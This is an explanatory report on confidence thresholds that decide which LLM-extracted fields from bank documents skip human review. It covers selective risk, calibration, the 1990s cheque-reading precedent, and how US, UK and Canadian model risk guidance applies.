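# Confidence thresholds for LLM pipelines in banks under model risk management rules

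## What is a confidence gate, and why would a bank use one?

A confidence gate is a rule that accepts an automated system's output without human review if the output's confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person. The confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, meant to show how likely the output is to be correct. Several US banks have used such gates on cheques since 1996. The outputs now increasingly come from large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large collections of text and produce answers by predicting likely words. An LLM can find the salary on a payslip or the interest rate in a loan agreement without special programming for each layout, but it can also return a wrong figure in the same form as a right one.

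Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe two options for a business without a gate. It can act on every output and let every error reach the next step, or it can have people check everything, in which case the number of reviewers limits how much work gets done. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a paper by staff of the Singapore bank OCBC, write that manual verification still makes up most of the cost of processing a document at most financial institutions. A gate is meant to save much of that cost while still having people check the outputs most likely to be wrong.

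### One document through the pipeline

Suppose a loan applicant uploads a scanned payslip. At intake, software identifies the file as a payslip and prepares the page image. At extraction, the LLM receives the image with a list of the fields the bank needs, such as employer, pay date, gross pay and account number, and returns a value for each. At scoring, each value gets a confidence score, which the gate then compares with the threshold. Values at or above the threshold go straight into the loan system. The others go into a queue, where a reviewer checks them against the page and confirms or corrects them.

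The OCBC design shows how much can go into the scoring stage. A vision-language model, which is an LLM that takes images as well as text, reads the values. Separately, optical character recognition, an older technique for turning images into text, records the words and their positions on the page. The system then gathers three sorts of evidence about each value:

- whether the print is legible and the two readings agree
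- whether the value sits where that field usually sits on documents with a similar layout
- whether the value passes rules of content, for example that net amount plus tax equals the gross amount, and whether a second, independent vision-language model returns the same value

A small statistical model combines all this into one estimated probability that the value is correct, and the gate acts on that probability.

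Banks use the term straight-through processing for handling an item from start to finish with no human review. The straight-through rate depends on whether the bank counts fields or documents. If a gate accepts 60% of fields and a form has ten of them, all ten pass only about 0.6% of the time if the scores are independent. In practice, low scores tend to cluster on the same bad scans, so more forms would pass without review, but the share of documents that do can still be far below the share of fields.

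A confidence gate determines how much human oversight each value gets. Values below the threshold have a human in the loop, meaning a person reviews and approves them before the bank uses them. Values above it have at most a human on the loop, meaning a person monitors the system and can intervene but does not approve each output.

### Ten thousand fields a day

For example, a bank might use an LLM to read 10,000 fields a day from loan documents. If the LLM gets 95% of them right, it makes 500 errors a day. The gate accepts 6,000 of the fields and sends the other 4,000 to reviewers.

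| | Fields | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 6,000 | 5,970 | 30 | 0.5% |
| Sent to review | 4,000 | 3,530 | 470 | 11.75% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |

The gate accepts 60% of all outputs, a share called coverage. Of the accepted outputs, 0.5% are wrong. This is the accepted error rate, known in the technical literature as selective risk. Before testing, the bank sets an error budget, which is the highest accepted error rate it will tolerate. This gate would meet a budget of 1% but not one of 0.1%.

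The bank could not have made this split from the 95% average, which gives the number of wrong fields, 500, but not which ones they are. If the bank accepted 6,000 fields at random, it should expect 300 errors among them, ten times as many as the gate lets through. The average also doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in one kind of document. It would be 95% if 8,500 typed fields contained 85 errors and 1,500 handwritten ones contained 415, or if the errors were spread evenly over every kind of document. To separate the 30 errors from the 470, the bank needs a measure that differs from field to field, which the score provides.

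The sorting also helps reviewers. Roughly one in every eight or nine fields they see contains an error, compared with one in 20 if they checked everything. However, the 470 errors still have to be corrected, and reviewers may miss some of them.

The 30 accepted errors also differ in severity. A misspelt street name is a nuisance, but an error in a critical field, meaning an extracted value such as an amount or an account number, does serious harm by itself. Jin and colleagues count a single wrongly approved critical field as a critical financial and compliance error. A bank that counts only total errors can't tell whether an accepted error rate of 0.5% consists of misspelt street names or wrong loan amounts.

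The bank chooses its threshold using a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples kept apart from the data used to train the system. Each label is the correct value, established independently. How high to set the threshold depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of a review. The 0.5% was measured on past documents and may no longer hold under distribution shift, when the data the gate processes in use differ from the data on which the bank tested it. A new payslip format from a large employer would be enough to cause such a shift.

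The example is also demanding. On three public collections of invoices and advertising order forms, Jin and colleagues' gate accepted between 49% and 72% of fields with a target of at most 10% wrong. That coverage is close to the example's 60%, but the example's error target is twenty times stricter.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate aspects of how good a confidence score is. A score is well calibrated if it matches the observed accuracy, so that about 90% of outputs scored 0.9 are correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

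The table applies two invented scores to the 10,000 fields.

| | Score given | Share actually correct | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.95 to all 10,000 fields | 95% | Yes | 0.50 |
| Score B | 0.70 to 6,000 fields | 99.5% | No | 0.78 |
| | 0.40 to the other 4,000 | 88.25% | No | |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for a gate, because every field has the same score. A threshold accepts either all 10,000 fields, including the 500 errors, or none. Score B is badly calibrated, since it gives 0.70 to fields that are almost always right. But a threshold of 0.5 on Score B produces the gate in the example, which accepts 6,000 fields with 30 errors among them.

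Score B's fault is also easier for a bank to repair than Score A's. Once the bank has labelled examples, it can replace 0.70 with 0.995 and 0.40 with 0.88, which calibrates Score B without changing its ranking. Replacing values doesn't help Score A, because fields that share one value would still share one afterwards. Alves and Vermeersch make the general point that a mapping that preserves order can correct miscalibration after the fact but doesn't change the ranking of answers.

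They also observed the contrast on real outputs, comparing several ways of scoring 10,705 answers from a small open model, nearly all to questions about short passages of text. The model's ratings of its own answers differed from the actual accuracy by only 0.07 on average, but they were barely better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A scorer they trained on the model's internal state was off by 0.22 on average but ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.88. At a threshold of 0.5, a gate using the self-ratings passed almost every answer, and 82% of those it passed were correct, compared with 80% with no gate. A gate using the trained scorer passed 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it passed were correct. Question answering by a small model differs from processing loan files, so these numbers will not carry over. The comparison still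 shows the risk of judging a gate by calibration alone, since the self-ratings were among the best-calibrated scores tested.

Calibration is still useful because it lets a bank estimate accuracy from the threshold. If a score is calibrated and the threshold is 0.99, the bank can expect accepted outputs to be at least 99% correct on average. Without calibration, the bank has to measure the accuracy of the accepted outputs.

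### The precedent of cheque reading

Banks faced this problem well before LLMs. Staff spent a great deal of time reading the amounts on cheques, and in the 1990s neural networks became good enough to do part of this work. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) describes a system that found the places on a cheque where the amount might be, cut each candidate into characters, recognised the characters and kept only strings that formed a valid amount. Each step added penalties for implausible choices, and the system chose the reading with the lowest total penalty.

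That total could not serve as a confidence score, because totals from different cheques are not comparable. So the designers estimated the probability of the winning reading given the image by comparing it with all the competing readings of the same cheque. If this confidence fell below a threshold, the system rejected the cheque and a human operator read it.

The results divide all cheques into three shares: correct, rejected and wrong. The bank had decided that an automatic reader would pay for itself if it read half of the cheques with less than 1% error and left the other half to operators. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new system got 82% correct, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong. Its predecessor had scored 68%, 31% and 1% on the same cheques. The error rate was therefore unchanged to the nearest percentage point, but the new system had greater coverage, which cut the number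 of cheques left for operators by almost half.

The 1% is a share of all cheques, whereas the accepted error rate counts only those the system read, which makes it 1 in 83, or about 1.2%. (The 0.3% and 0.5% in the loan example differ for the same reason.) Also, 1% of 646 cheques is only six or seven, too few to estimate an error rate precisely. The system's use in banks is a stronger recommendation. NCR, a maker of bank equipment, built it into its cheque readers, and from June 1996 it ran in several US banks, where it was soon reading millions of cheques a day.

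The cheque reader is stronger evidence for the economics of a confidence gate than for any particular LLM pipeline. It looked for one amount, in a format with strict rules, and its score came directly from the calculation that produced the answer. A loan file has dozens of kinds of field, some of them free text. As an LLM writes, it computes probabilities for the next piece of text, but Alves and Vermeersch note that none of these is the probability that the whole answer is correct.

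### Model risk management

Banks rely on models to set credit limits, value property, price loans and flag suspicious payments. Model risk is the potential for harm, chiefly financial, from decisions based on a model's output, either because the model is flawed or because a sound model is used for something it does not fit. Model risk management is the set of controls banks use to limit this risk: a list of the models in use, records of how each one works, limits on its use, and regular checks on its performance. The central control is validation, in which people able to challenge a model's developers critically test whether it works as intended and where its limits lie. Banks need these controls because a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every file of a certain type for months. The losses can threaten the bank itself, so supervisors also take an interest. It is less clear how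 far the formal rules apply to LLMs, since the US guidance of April 2026, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI from its scope. Even so, Jin and colleagues write that banks' model-risk and audit staff require a traceable reason for every straight-through decision, and they designed their score to show the factors behind each acceptance or rejection.

### How far banks use LLMs on documents

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms answered the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of these firms, 86% were using AI, and generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs, accounted for 17% of uses. The comparison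 is rough because the categories and respondents differ, but the increase is hard to doubt.

These figures cover insurers and investment firms as well as banks, and AI of every kind. There is less evidence on documents in particular. The European Banking Authority (EBA) treats document processing as an established use. Its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which went to 85 banks, asks about it twice, once for compliance and once for internal processes. Computer Weekly reports that "document intelligence management" stood at 69% among uses of AI in a survey of more than 1,500 senior executives by Finastra, which sells software to banks and has an interest in high numbers.

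Banks are much more cautious about letting AI act on documents without review than about letting it read them. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association found its banks put document review and similar support for human judgement ahead of autonomous decisions. In the British survey, 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. DIGIT reports that 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules and 2% had broadly autonomous agents. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes. A confidence gate on extracted fields is one of the rule-bound systems, but a wrong account number that passes it can still lead to a wrong payment.

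## Do US model risk rules cover an LLM pipeline?

US model risk guidance covers some parts of an LLM pipeline, but not the LLM itself. Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. In April 2026 they replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models since 2011, with SR 26-2, and left generative AI out of the new text. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework that covers generative AI but places no duties on banks. A bank that runs a confidence gate therefore has to work out which parts of its pipeline the guidance covers and how to control the rest.

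### SR 11-7, the guidance of 2011

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on risk and valuation models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, and did too little to challenge the results independently. For 15 years after it was issued, SR 11-7 was the standard US banks used to develop, validate and oversee their models.

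SR 11-7 was guidance, not a regulation, but the consultancy Protiviti (2026) describes it as prescriptive and writes that examiners could criticize banks for not complying. It also fit LLMs poorly. The American Banker piece, which is otherwise critical of the agencies, concedes that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to LLMs created uncertainty about compliance and slowed careful use of them.

The agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of experience and industry feedback, and advances in modelling over that time. The OCC issued the same guidance to national banks as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew a handbook on model risk, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell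 describes the new approach as more flexible, with a narrower definition of "model".

### What SR 26-2 contains

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as the sums in a spreadsheet. It also excludes rule-based software that always gives the same result for the same input, as long as no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies the software's design or use.

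How much control a model needs depends mainly on its materiality, which has two components, exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can sometimes measure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally counts as riskier than other models. If a bank judges a model immaterial, the bank may only need to keep the model on a list, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

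Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its input data. A simple model can therefore need strict control if much depends on it. The agencies also advise banks to assess risk across models, since models that share data or methods can fail together. For example, if a bank uses one LLM to read payslips, tax returns and bank statements, a fault in it could affect all three at once, and comparing the documents with one another might not reveal the error.

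SR 26-2 keeps the idea of effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A junior analyst who reports to the manager responsible for cutting review costs, for example, would be badly placed to argue for a higher confidence threshold. But the agencies do not prescribe a reporting structure. They write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff.

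Validation itself has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the design: the choice of method, the assumptions, the data and the tests during development. Where theory is of little help, the bank can compare the model with other models or use techniques that show which inputs drive its output.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what turned out to be true. If the errors persistently exceed limits that the bank has set, the model may need adjustment or replacement.
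- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or market conditions change.

Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need prevents this, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and add controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For instance, a bank that needed to start an extraction pipeline early could have people review every output until validation was complete.

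The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. A vendor may keep its code, training data and methods secret, so the bank often knows less about the model than about one it built itself. The bank should still learn what it can about the design and the development data, have its own staff or outsiders validate the product, and keep comparing outputs with outcomes. If the bank customises the product, it should document and justify the changes.

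The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Smaller banks generally fall outside it, unless they have many complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking. A small bank that read a few hundred loan files a month would probably have little reason to use the guidance, but one that processed loan applications for dozens of online lenders might have reason to.

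### How far SR 26-2 binds a bank

The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". They add in a footnote that supervisors may still act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". Unsafe or unsound practice is a long-standing legal ground for enforcement against US banks and does not depend on any guidance on models.

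The qualification changes what an examiner has to show. Suppose a bank has never validated the model that scores its extracted fields. Under SR 26-2, the examiner can't criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance. But if wrong account numbers have been passing the gate and misdirecting customers' payments for months, the examiner can argue that running the gate without validation was an unsafe practice. That argument is easiest to make after the damage has happened, when validation can no longer prevent it.

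The American Banker piece argues that the guidance may have more force than its label suggests. It reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. But that act concerns whether an agency must submit a measure to Congress, so such a finding would not by itself let examiners enforce SR 26-2. The piece's prediction that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge generative AI is more convincing, because news reports from 2026 describe similar questions.

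### The exclusion of generative AI

In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving." SR 26-2 does not define "generative" or "agentic" AI.

The same footnote also says that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the right controls for any tool, process or system the guidance doesn't cover. The exclusion therefore leaves the bank responsible for the LLM but without an agreed method for validating it. The footnote adds that the principles do apply to traditional statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it is hard to argue that a whole pipeline is exempt from the guidance because one component is an LLM.

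### The pipeline, part by part

SR 26-2 gives no example of a mixed pipeline, so the classification below is an interpretation of the agencies' wording, not an official position. It covers components like those in the OCBC design and some common alternatives.

| Part of the pipeline | Likely position under SR 26-2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LLM that reads the document | Outside | Generative AI |
| Second LLM that repeats or judges the reading | Outside | Generative AI |
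| LLM's rating of its own answer | Outside | The LLM itself produces the score |
| Optical character recognition | Unclear | Often non-generative AI, but its output is mostly text |
| Separate statistical model that scores each value | Inside | It turns data into an estimated probability |
| Threshold set on a calibration set | Inside, with the scoring model | Its design rests on statistics |
| Check that net amount plus tax equals gross | Outside | Simple arithmetic |
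| Rule that a person sees every loan above a fixed amount | Outside | Fixed rule with no statistical basis |
| Credit model that uses the extracted income | Inside | Traditional statistical model |

The scoring model is the component of the gate that most clearly fits the agencies' definition of a model, because it uses a statistical method to turn evidence about a value into an estimated probability. The definition covers only complex methods, but a scorer probably qualifies even if it is a short formula with five or six inputs. Many credit scorecards are no more complicated, and few people would deny that they are models. The OCC also withdrew its separate bulletin on credit scoring when it issued the new guidance, which suggests that it sees such scorecards as ordinary models.

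A stronger objection is that the scorer has no purpose apart from the LLM, so a bank could describe the pipeline as a single generative AI system and treat all of it as excluded. The definition of a model includes the word "system", which gives this reading some support. But the footnote excludes generative AI models and expressly keeps non-generative ones within the principles. If adding an LLM took everything around it out of scope, a bank could remove an established credit model from the guidance by having an LLM fill in its inputs. The agencies probably did not intend this.

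It is less clear whether the definition covers the threshold. Comparing a score of 0.93 with a threshold of 0.90 is a fixed rule, and the definition excludes fixed rules only when no statistical theory underlies their design or use. If a bank chose 0.90 because tests on a calibration set showed an accepted error rate within its error budget, the choice has a statistical basis, and it makes sense to validate the threshold together with the score. If a manager chose 0.90 just because it seemed high enough, the rule might fall outside the definition, but the bank would have no evidence that the threshold works.

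On this reading, the guidance's coverage clearly doesn't match the risk. A bank that builds a separate scorer has a covered model in its gate, while a bank that lets the LLM rate its own answers may not. Yet in the tests by Alves and Vermeersch, the trained scorer separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the self-ratings did. A bank that wanted to minimise paperwork would therefore have a reason to choose the worse design. That incentive is probably weak, because departing from SR 26-2 brings no criticism by itself.

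In practice, a bank can't validate the scorer without measuring the LLM as well, because outcomes analysis compares the scores with whether the LLM read each value correctly. The LLM in the earlier example makes 500 errors a day, and the gate accepts 30 of them. Suppose an update cuts the total to 300, but more of the remaining errors are plausible figures taken from the right part of the page. The unchanged scorer might now let 90 of them through. The accepted error rate would then triple from 0.5% to 1.5%, even though the LLM had become more accurate. A validator who excluded the LLM because it is generative would not find the cause of the increase.

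The guidance also applies indirectly to an LLM when other models use its output. The agencies list input quality among the factors that determine a model's inherent risk. If a credit model uses income figures that an LLM extracted from payslips, extraction errors are a data-quality problem for the credit model, and its validators should want to know how common they are. They may therefore have to ask for evidence about the gate, even if the bank does not list the gate as a model.

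### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in ordinary business. The bulletin's term for AI, "super intelligence", follows an executive order of autumn 2026. It covers the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A system doesn't need to surpass human ability to be covered, so an LLM that reads payslips counts.

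The framework covers some of what SR 26-2 leaves out. In a footnote, the OCC says that the April principles apply to non-generative and non-agentic models, and that the new framework is therefore "more applicable to generative and agentic" systems. So for a pipeline like the one above, an OCC examiner could use the April guidance for the scorer and the November framework for the LLM.

But the framework sets no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for it. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) adds that banks typically comply closely with such guidance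 even though it isn't legally binding. Compliance officers still have reason to prepare answers to the questions it may lead examiners to ask.

The main principle is that control could increase with the consequences of failure or misuse. A bank may classify a use by what could go wrong, how much power to act it gives the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

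The same contrast can arise between two gates that use an identical LLM, scorer and threshold. One passes contract dates into an index that staff use to find old files. A wrong date wastes someone's time, and the bank can correct it once someone notices. The other passes account numbers into outgoing payments, where a wrong number sends money to a stranger and the bank may not get it back. Under the OCC's principle, the payment gate may warrant direct human review, more independent validation and less freedom to act.

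Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors a bank might consider when it classifies a use. They include the consequence of the decision and whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers, the system's autonomy and permissions, the sensitivity of the data, and links to other systems. A bank may assess a use before deployment and again after material changes. The framework also includes an example method for sorting uses into risk tiers, but the method is for examiners, and banks do not have to adopt it.

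### Human oversight and validation in the framework

The framework covers both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a person on the loop generally needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. How much involvement is appropriate may depend on consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume, among other factors. (The OCC prepared the framework itself with the assistance of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it, which is human-in-the-loop oversight.)

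The words "practical ability" set a demanding standard for human-on-the-loop oversight. In the earlier example, the gate accepts 6,000 fields a day without review. An employee who receives a monthly average of the confidence scores cannot stop a bad payment, even if their job description includes overseeing the system. To intervene, someone needs recent information about errors, the power to stop the gate, and enough time to act before the bank uses an accepted field. If the bank sends a payment seconds after the gate accepts the account number, human-on-the-loop oversight can protect only later customers.

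Volume is harder to interpret because it can count both for and against review. At high volume, even a low error rate can produce many errors. Thirty accepted errors a day add up to 7,500 over 250 working days. But high volume also makes it expensive for people to review everything, and tired reviewers may miss errors. To decide whether to require review, the bank also needs to know what each type of error costs.

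The framework's treatment of validation is the closest the federal agencies have come to a method for generative AI. Morrison Foerster reports that certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for developing, using, validating, governing and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to four things:

- the potential consequences of the use
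- how quickly the system changes
- its non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs
- its reliance on third parties or on continuously updated models

The last three are typical of LLMs and less common in the models the agencies wrote SR 11-7 for. A bank that builds its own credit scorecard usually decides when to change it, but if it rents an LLM, the vendor may replace the model on its own schedule. Annual validation might be enough for the scorecard, but the LLM in use could be a different version from the one the bank last validated. Non-determinism also affects test design. If the LLM reads the same smudged payslip correctly on four attempts out of five, a single test run has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Running each test document several times would make it much easier to find.

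Outcomes analysis is probably the most useful of the three parts of validation for an LLM whose inner workings a bank can't inspect. The bank can compare extracted values with verified ones without knowing how the LLM reads documents. Conceptual soundness is harder to judge. SR 26-2 suggests benchmarking against other models when theoretical evaluation is impractical. The agencies wrote this for models within its scope, but the technique also works for an LLM. The bank could give two LLMs the same documents and study the cases where they disagree. It would still need verified values, because both models may make the same mistake.

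Morrison Foerster's summary also mentions that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Average performance alone may not reveal errors in critical fields, because those fields may be a small share of the total.

### State supervisors and routine examinations

Many US banks have a state charter and both state and federal supervisors. On September 16, 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state agencies, released a framework to help state examiners assess AI (press release, republished by Targeted News Service). Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (by number, not by assets).

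The state playbook matters most for smaller banks. According to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026), it covers generative AI that remains outside the federal model risk guidance. A state-chartered bank with $5 billion in assets could therefore have to answer a state examiner's questions about the LLM in its pipeline, even if SR 26-2 is of little relevance because of the bank's size and its use of an LLM.

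Federal examiners were already asking banks about AI before the OCC issued its framework. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Daily Record, 2026), a June Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, described questions from the OCC and the Federal Reserve in routine examinations. The examiners wanted banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about human oversight, limits on a system's access to data, "kill switches", who has the authority to intervene, and what happens if a vendor fails. One source said AI comes up in every bank examination.

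The sources also said the agencies were gathering information and not yet prescribing practices. Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October US regulators were also asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, so they are better evidence of the topics than of how common or demanding the questions are. Still, they suggest that a bank should be able to explain its gate to an examiner even though SR 26-2 excludes the LLM.

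Banks can also use material from the US Treasury. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that in February the Treasury issued a lexicon of AI terms and a risk management framework for financial services, the first two of six planned resources.

The federal agencies have said they will revisit generative AI. The OCC's April bulletin said they planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects views from banks and the public and imposes no new duties. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) still described it as a plan in early July. Neither Schroeder's November report nor the executive summary of the OCC framework mentions the request's publication, which is only weak evidence that the agencies had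 not issued it by then.

### A gap or useful flexibility?

The American Banker piece accepts that SR 11-7 did not fit LLMs and that the agencies were right to remove it, but criticizes the exclusion because they put nothing in its place. Its particular concern is networks of agents, where errors spread as one system's output becomes the next one's input and nobody is clearly accountable for them. A gate that only accepts or rejects extracted fields is simpler, but accountability can be unclear there too. If the LLM, the scorer and the payment system belong to three departments, each department can meet its own targets while no one is responsible for incorrect payments.

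Some officials want stricter rules or more freedom for supervisors to act. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, which excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism. Her objection was broader than SR 26-2, but it is also relevant to that guidance, which rules out criticism for non-compliance. An examiner who sees a badly tested gate may have to wait until the problem is serious enough to count as unsafe or unlawful before criticizing it.

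One argument for flexibility is that AI changes quickly, and the Daily Record's sources feared that formal guidance could soon be out of date. For example, a rule based on one method of scoring an LLM's answers might require banks to keep using that method after better ones had appeared. Another argument is the cost of compliance. In its news release on SR 26-2, the OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and promote risk-based examination. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, favours a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses of AI. It would make little sense to require the same validation file for an index of old contracts as for a payment system.

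Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure that AI systems operate safely. Stanley (2026) notes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical at the current speed of progress, but argues that banks must confront the risks anyway. In a May speech that The Daily Record quotes, Bowman observed that banks were relying on existing frameworks for AI and said that regulators should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future".

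Both sides expect banks to control generative AI. They disagree mainly about whether supervisors should set a minimum standard and be able to enforce it before anything goes wrong. The speed of change in AI is a strong argument against rules about particular techniques, but a weaker one against rules about results. A requirement to fix an error budget in advance and keep evidence that the gate meets it would still apply when the LLM changes. However, a single permitted error rate would be a mistake because errors differ so much in severity. SR 26-2 contains no such rate, so the bank has to choose its own limit for each use and be ready to defend it.

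## Which decisions need a person whatever the confidence score?

Some limits on automated decisions depend on the kind of decision, and they hold even when a confidence score of 0.999 indicates that the system has probably read a document correctly. The strictest limits concern decisions with serious effects on individuals, above all refusals of credit. Few rules require a person to check how a system extracts a fact from a document, but when an extracted fact leads automatically to a refusal, the limits on the refusal affect the extraction too.

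### When reading a payslip decides a loan

Suppose a lender caps monthly repayments at 36% of gross monthly income. An applicant asks for a loan with repayments of €900 a month, so she needs a monthly income of at least €2,500. Her payslip shows €3,400, but the LLM reads the 3 as a 2 and returns €2,400. The value scores 0.97, above the gate's threshold of 0.95, so it goes into the loan system. Repayments now appear to take 37.5% of her income, not 26.5%, and the system refuses the loan.

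The reading of the payslip effectively determined the outcome, because a fixed rule turned it into a refusal and nobody looked at the payslip in between, although the bank formally treats reading and deciding as separate steps. The same €1,000 error would not matter for an applicant who earned €6,400, since €900 is well under 36% of both the correct and the misread income.

A bank can test for this in each application by changing the extracted value within a plausible range, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the outcome changes. If it does, and no person examines the file before the outcome takes effect, the extracted value effectively determines the decision. The bank could then send every income below €2,500 to a reviewer, whatever its confidence score. The reviewer has to see the payslip itself, because someone who sees only "€2,400" and the 36% rule will reach the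 same wrong refusal.

This routing protects applicants only from errors that count against them. If the LLM reads €2,400 as €3,400, the bank may grant a loan the customer can't afford, and this routing won't send the file to a reviewer because the loan wasn't refused. The bank still needs an error budget for those cases.

### Model risk rules in the UK and Canada

SR 26-2 in the US excludes generative AI. The British and Canadian rules don't, but they also don't require a person to approve each output.

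In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles in *SS1/23* (2023). They cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. The principles took effect on May 17, 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. They do not apply to other banks, but *PS6/23*, the accompanying policy statement, states that firms of every size must manage the risks of their models.

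SS1/23 defines a model broadly enough to include an LLM, since both the input and the output can be qualitative. In a letter that RegAlert republished, the regulator describes the principles as technology-agnostic, says they deliberately include factors relevant to AI, and announces plans to build on them in 2026. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the principles to complex fixed rules that are not models but strongly affect business decisions, so a bank would gain little by arguing that its threshold is only a rule.

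The latest amendments, in PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), took effect on April 23, 2026 and did not change this approach. They give banks that receive their first internal-model permission 12 months to comply, and bring stress-test models at internal-model banks under SS1/23. When the law firm Addleshaw Goddard surveyed the field, the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, had issued no AI rules of its own but had indicated that guidance on good and bad practice would come at the end of 2026.

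Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), issued the final version of *Guideline E-23* on September 11, 2025, according to Dentons' *Model risk management for federally regulated financial institutions*. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027 for all federally regulated banks and insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods. During the consultation, firms asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI granted no blanket exclusion and left each bank to rate the risk of its own use. It added that its principles are the same for every type of algorithm.

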